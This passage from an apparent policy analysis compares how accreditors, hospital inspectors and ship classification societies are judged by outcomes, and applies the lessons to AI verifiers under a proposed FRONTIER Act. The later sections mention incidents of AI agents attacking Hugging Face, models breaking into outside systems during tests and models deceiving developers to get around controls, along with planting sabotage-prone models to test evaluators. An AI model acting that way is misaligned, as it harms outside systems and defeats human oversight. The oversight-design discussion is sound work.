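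Poor scores had some consequences, mostly informal. The committee could embarrass an accreditor, but the Department could not withdraw recognition just because the accreditor's colleges fell below a set graduation rate. In 2016 the seven regional accreditors announced a more formal review of colleges with low graduation rates. The draft federal rules of 2026 put more emphasis on student outcomes and earnings, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Education Proposes Sweeping Changes to Accreditation Regulations* (2026). That may give future reviews more force, although the same draft makes it easier for new accreditors to enter, and they have no outcomes to judge.

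Published averages can also mislead. Colleges overseen by an accreditor of selective universities will have better graduation rates than colleges that admit almost everyone, even if the accreditor does no useful work. A fair comparison would have to adjust for the students each college enrols, which requires good data from many colleges.

### Re-inspecting accredited hospitals

Medicare's traditional validation survey avoids much of this problem because two inspectors examine the same hospital. State inspectors carry out a full inspection within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor found. CMS then calculates

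disparity rate = re-inspections where the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all re-inspections.

| Hospitals, excluding psychiatric hospitals | 2019 fiscal year | October 2019 to early March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-inspected by the state | 99 | 40 |
| State found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 45% |

The official rate arguably understates the problem because it includes hospitals that had no serious deficiencies to miss. In 2019, the state found serious deficiencies at 48 hospitals, and accreditors had missed at least one such deficiency at 88% of them. CMS stopped the surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did none in the 2021 fiscal year.

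Some of these misses may not be the accreditor's fault, because a hospital can deteriorate in 60 days and inspectors can disagree. An inspection also counts as a miss even if the accreditor reported all but one of the serious deficiencies the state found. Building faults are a large part of the total, which helps explain why accreditors of home health agencies, whose staff work in patients' homes, had a rate of only 8% in 2019.

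Small samples make it hard to compare accreditors. In the 2020 period, DNV missed serious deficiencies at six of nine re-inspected hospitals (67%), while the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, missed them at 10 of 26 (38%). With so few re-inspections, DNV's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, so these figures don't show that DNV was worse.

A bad result had clearer consequences for hospitals than for accreditors. When the state found a serious deficiency, CMS put the hospital under state supervision until it complied and could end its participation in Medicare, while the accreditor received feedback. The Joint Commission's psychiatric programme had a disparity rate of 100% in the 2020 period, based on only five inspections. When CMS reviewed the programme for continued recognition in 2022, it reported minimal concerns, which the Joint Commission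 corrected. Five inspections were too few to condemn the programme, but the result was a good reason to do more re-inspections.

Under a CMS rule due to take effect in June 2027, an accreditor that performs poorly will have to publish a correction plan, as a memo from CMS (2026) explains. It will have ten business days to submit the plan, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*. Accreditors will also have to withdraw accreditation from any facility that CMS expels from Medicare, because some expelled facilities had kept theirs. They will not be allowed to hold mock inspections for a client before its first inspection or in the 12 months before a renewal, according to the press release from CMS (2026).

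But the same rule replaces the independent re-inspections with visits in which state officials watch accreditors work. The American Hospital Association says this will reduce the burden on hospitals. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have measured disparities in both process and outcome, but the 2026 memo mentions only a "process disparity rate".

Watching inspectors can reveal poor technique that a re-inspection would not explain. It is less useful for detecting leniency, because an inspector accompanied by a state official has a strong reason to be thorough, and it can't show how the accreditor behaves on the many visits nobody watches. According to the final rule, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*, some facilities said they knew when their accreditor was due, even though the inspections were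 supposed to be unannounced. CMS would learn more by watching some inspections and independently repeating others.

### Ranking ship inspectors by detentions

Shipping has a larger and more regular test of its assurance providers. Private classification societies inspect ships and, on behalf of the country where a ship is registered, certify that it meets international safety rules. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society. But when the ship visits a foreign port, government inspectors, whom the owner can't choose, may board it and detain it if it is dangerous.

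Port authorities in Europe and Canada pool their ship inspection results through an agreement called the Paris MoU. Its ranking of the societies that certify ships counts a detention only when the society shares responsibility for it. Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) lists 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections (0.14%) of ships certified by DNV, which also runs the hospital accreditor. At the other end, Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping had six in 106 inspections (5.7%) and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 (4.0%). They were the only two named societies to receive a low rating.

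The Paris MoU treats a 2% detention rate as normal and allows for chance. Its limits match the formula

limit for a low rating = 0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × N),

where N is the number of inspections. For Hellas, the limit rounds to five detentions, so it was only one over. The corresponding formula for a high rating subtracts the allowance for chance instead of adding it. For societies with few inspections, the Paris MoU puts this limit at zero, so a society without detentions can rate high on a short record. Intermaritime Certification Services did so with 78 inspections, although a society with a normal 2% detention rate would have about a 21% chance of the same luck.

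Poor ratings have modest consequences. The 2026 ratings have fed into the risk profiles of individual ships since 1 July, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. These profiles help port authorities decide which ships to inspect and how often. A shipowner who picks a poorly rated society can therefore expect more inspections, which take time and money. This reduces the value of a lenient certificate without anyone having to prove that the society was dishonest.

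It has not been enough to reform the worst societies in Asia and the Pacific. In the Tokyo MoU's *Performance of Recognized Organization*, the equivalent ranking for that region, Cosmos Marine Bureau had 22 detentions in 431 inspections between 2023 and 2025, and Union Bureau of Shipping had 27 in 651. The Tokyo MoU had already rated both low a year earlier, when Cosmos had 17 in 452 and Union had 19 in 612. Both rankings include 2023 and 2024, so the increase comes from replacing 2022 with 2025. Judging roughly by the number of inspections, neither society seems to have lost much business.

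These societies may attract owners of old ships whom other societies would refuse, so their high detention rates may partly reflect their clients. Port authorities can still reasonably inspect those ships more often, but closing a society on this evidence alone would be harder to justify.

AI regulators could copy the practice of basing clients' treatment on their provider's rating. If a government re-checked the clients of poorly rated evaluators more often, a developer would gain less from choosing one of those evaluators. But ship inspectors produce thousands of results, and both they and Medicare's re-inspectors count unsafe ships or hospitals without waiting for sinkings or deaths.

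### Losing a licence under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would make outcomes a ground for revoking a verifier's licence. It would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write regulations listing the findings for which an IVO's licence must be revoked. One is that models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Others include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. Because the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits, losing the licence would be the main penalty they face.

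This ground could apply without a catastrophe, for example if a repeat assessment found that a developer's safeguards had been inadequate all along. A catastrophe also wouldn't prove that the IVO was wrong, because the bill weighs expected benefits against risk, and an unlucky disaster could follow a correct verdict. The Under Secretary would have to judge how large the risk had looked beforehand, the same uncertain estimate that made the original assessment difficult.

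An IVO could keep its licence if it showed that

1. it had identified the fault in a report to the government and recommended corrections good enough to fix it, and
2. the failure happened because the developer did not make those corrections, not because of any shortcoming in the IVO's own work.

This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put bad news in writing, because a regular or supplemental report would protect it in a way that a private warning to the developer's executives would not. Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's controls on an internal coding agent are too weak and recommends a specific fix. The developer ignores it, and in August that weakness allows the agent to cause a catastrophe. The IVO should keep its licence. If it had instead approved the controls in March and noticed the weakness only in July, a hurried supplemental report might satisfy the first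 condition, but the earlier mistake would probably count against it under the second.

The exception does not cover an IVO whose client deceived it. On the bill's wording, the IVO would lose its licence even if the developer hid evidence so well that no reasonable assessor would have found it. This rule gives IVOs a reason to test what developers tell them. But it would also punish careful IVOs for their clients' dishonesty, so the Under Secretary may be reluctant to apply it.

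The government has the power to order extra assessments, which it could use to gather evidence before any disaster. An extra assessment could repeat an IVO's work, check whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or look for new risks after an incident or a substantial change to a model. Both the developer and the IVO must keep the full report and supporting materials for at least five years, so a second assessor could see what the first one knew. The bill doesn't require the developer to keep a copy of the model as it was when it was first assessed, though having one would make a re-check much more accurate.

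### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an IVO has five clients for five years, and each client has a 1% chance of a disaster every year. Each client avoids disaster in a given year with a probability of 0.99, and there are 25 client-years. If the risks are independent, the chance of a clean record is

0.99²⁵ = 78%.

Now suppose another IVO is so lenient that each of its clients has a 3% chance of disaster, three times the risk for the first IVO's clients. It still has a 47% chance (0.97²⁵) of a clean record.

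| Record | 0.1% yearly risk | 0.3% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk | 3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 clients, 5 years | 98% clean | 93% clean | 78% clean | 47% clean |
| 5 clients, 10 years | 95% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 5 clients, 20 years | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

If a regulator thinks an IVO is equally likely to be careful (1% yearly risk) or lenient (3%), five clean years should raise its confidence that the IVO is careful only from 50% to 62%. A clean record of 25 client-years can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a yearly risk as high as 11%.

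A disaster is more informative, but not decisive. A regulator that revoked an IVO's licence after any disaster would remove 53% of lenient IVOs within five years, but also 22% of careful ones. If the risks were 0.3% for a lenient IVO's clients and 0.1% for a careful one's, it would remove only 7% of lenient IVOs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster among a lenient IVO's five clients, the regulator would have to wait about 20 years if the risk were 3%, and about 200 years if it were 0.3%.

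Real records would probably be even less informative. Developers may use the same tools or make the same mistakes, so five clients can provide fewer than five independent tests. The technology also changes quickly. By the time an IVO has a ten-year record, it will have replaced most of its methods and probably many of its staff.

### Re-checks and planted faults

A re-check gives a result within weeks or months, as it did in Gujarat and at Medicare's hospitals. AI models are easier to re-check than hospitals because a saved copy doesn't deteriorate between visits, so two evaluators could test exactly the same model months apart. They could not do this for a company's security practices or its staff's willingness to report problems, because those change over time.

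Re-checks are better at exposing a wrong approval than at confirming a right one. If a second evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the finding is usually easy to confirm by repeating the successful test. But if neither finds one, both may have missed it, especially if they use similar methods.

The regulator can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting faults, because it then knows what an evaluator should find. For instance, it could ask specialists to train a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage code, or to remove one important safeguard from a copy of a system. It would then see whether the evaluator found the fault.

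Suppose a good evaluator misses 10% of such faults and a poor one misses 40%. A test that gives each of them ten faults and flags anyone who misses three or more would catch the poor evaluator 83% of the time and wrongly flag the good one 7% of the time. The test might take a few months and is far more accurate than waiting five years for a disaster.

Planted faults mainly test skill, though. An evaluator that knows it is examining the regulator's model has no client to please and so no reason to be lenient. To detect leniency, the regulator would have to hide the fault in an apparently ordinary assignment, much as undercover inspectors took cars to New York's testing stations. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so evaluators would see through an invented client. The regulator would need a real developer's help, and that developer might warn its evaluator. Artificial faults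 may also be easier to find than natural ones, so an evaluator could do well on the test and still miss important faults in real models.

### Near misses and reported incidents

A near miss is an event that would have become a disaster if another safeguard had failed or circumstances had been slightly different. If there are 20 near misses for every disaster, a careful IVO whose clients have a 1% yearly risk of disaster should see about five near misses in 25 client-years, while a lenient one whose clients have a 3% risk should see about 15. A regulator that investigated any IVO with ten or more near misses would investigate the lenient one about 93% of the time and the careful one about 3%. These figures assume that developers notice and report every near miss, and that near misses increase in proportion to disasters.

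The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the data. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Besides catastrophes, these incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report on the incidents, but it would be aggregated and anonymised, so customers and investors could not use it to compare IVOs. The Under Secretary could compare them privately.

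Many incidents occurred in 2026 besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Incidents like these reveal weak safeguards without anyone having to wait for a catastrophe. But some of them might not be reportable under the bill, since its definitions don't explain what counts as loss of control.

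Scoring evaluators by incidents is also hard. METR's June assessment of an OpenAI model relied partly on incidents that OpenAI chose to share. A regulator that counted the Hugging Face attack against METR might therefore have punished it for not acting on evidence it never saw. A configuration error during a test also should not automatically count against whoever last assessed the model.

A simple count of incidents would also penalise evaluators whose clients monitor well and report honestly, because those developers will find and report more incidents than ones that barely look. A better measure would take into account whether the evaluator had examined the relevant safeguard, what evidence it had, and whether it had warned of the weakness. The regulator could also give more weight to incidents that outsiders discovered, because neither the developer nor its evaluator can keep those out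 of the count by looking less carefully.

### How providers might respond

If a provider loses its licence when its clients fail, it will prefer clients that are unlikely to fail. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year from each client and its licence is worth $30 million. A client with a 3% yearly chance of causing revocation has an expected cost of $900,000 a year, so the IVO would still take the client. At 10%, the expected cost is $3 million, and the IVO would refuse the client or charge much more.

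Refusal can be useful, because if no competent IVO will vouch for a developer, perhaps that developer should not be building such powerful models. But an IVO may refuse a developer because it is new or its research is unfamiliar, or because the IVO can't tell how dangerous it is. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't require any of them to accept such a developer and provides no public assessor as a last resort, yet a very large developer without an IVO could face daily fines. In education, judging accreditors on raw graduation rates would similarly encourage them to avoid colleges that teach disadvantaged students.

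Another risk is that IVOs become over-cautious. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence for missing a fault, but no ground for revocation specifically concerns false alarms. An IVO would therefore be safest listing every conceivable weakness, so that it could later say it had warned of the right one. Since an unfavourable report carries no automatic penalty, this probably wouldn't stop many models from being released, but it would bury important warnings among trivial ones. The requirement to recommend adequate corrections limits this somewhat, because vague warnings wouldn't be enough.

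Medicare's disparity rate has the same bias. It counts the serious deficiencies that an accreditor missed but not those it reported wrongly, and even a minor citation can count as a match. An accreditor could therefore improve its score by citing more minor faults everywhere. Gujarat's accuracy pay was better in this respect because it rewarded auditors for matching the re-checks rather than for reporting more pollution. Re-checks of AI evaluators could also record false alarms, though it is hard to prove that a warning about a rare danger was unjustified.

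Every party will also have reason to dispute the blame. The IVO can say the developer withheld evidence, the developer can say the recommended correction would not have worked, and both can say they were unlucky. ACICS used similar arguments, and some were reasonable. A regulator could judge these claims better if the IVO had recorded in advance what it tested, what it could not test and how confident it was. The bill requires the first two, but not a numerical estimate of confidence.

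Revocation may then leave clients without a provider if the remaining IVOs are too busy to take them on. ACICS's colleges had 18 months to find a new accreditor. The bill's section on IVOs gives developers no such period, though the Under Secretary could probably create one by regulation. During such a period, developers would be releasing models based on assessments that the government no longer trusted.

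Medicare has a much better fallback. State inspectors already examine the hospitals that don't use an accreditor, so they could take over some of the others. A government institute able to assess frontier developers itself would serve the same purpose for AI, and would make a threat to revoke a licence more credible. The Under Secretary could use smaller penalties first, such as barring an IVO from taking new clients or re-checking all of its work for a year. But the bill would make revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary found that verified models had failed and the exception didn't apply, so an official who wanted to avoid the disruption might decline to make that finding.
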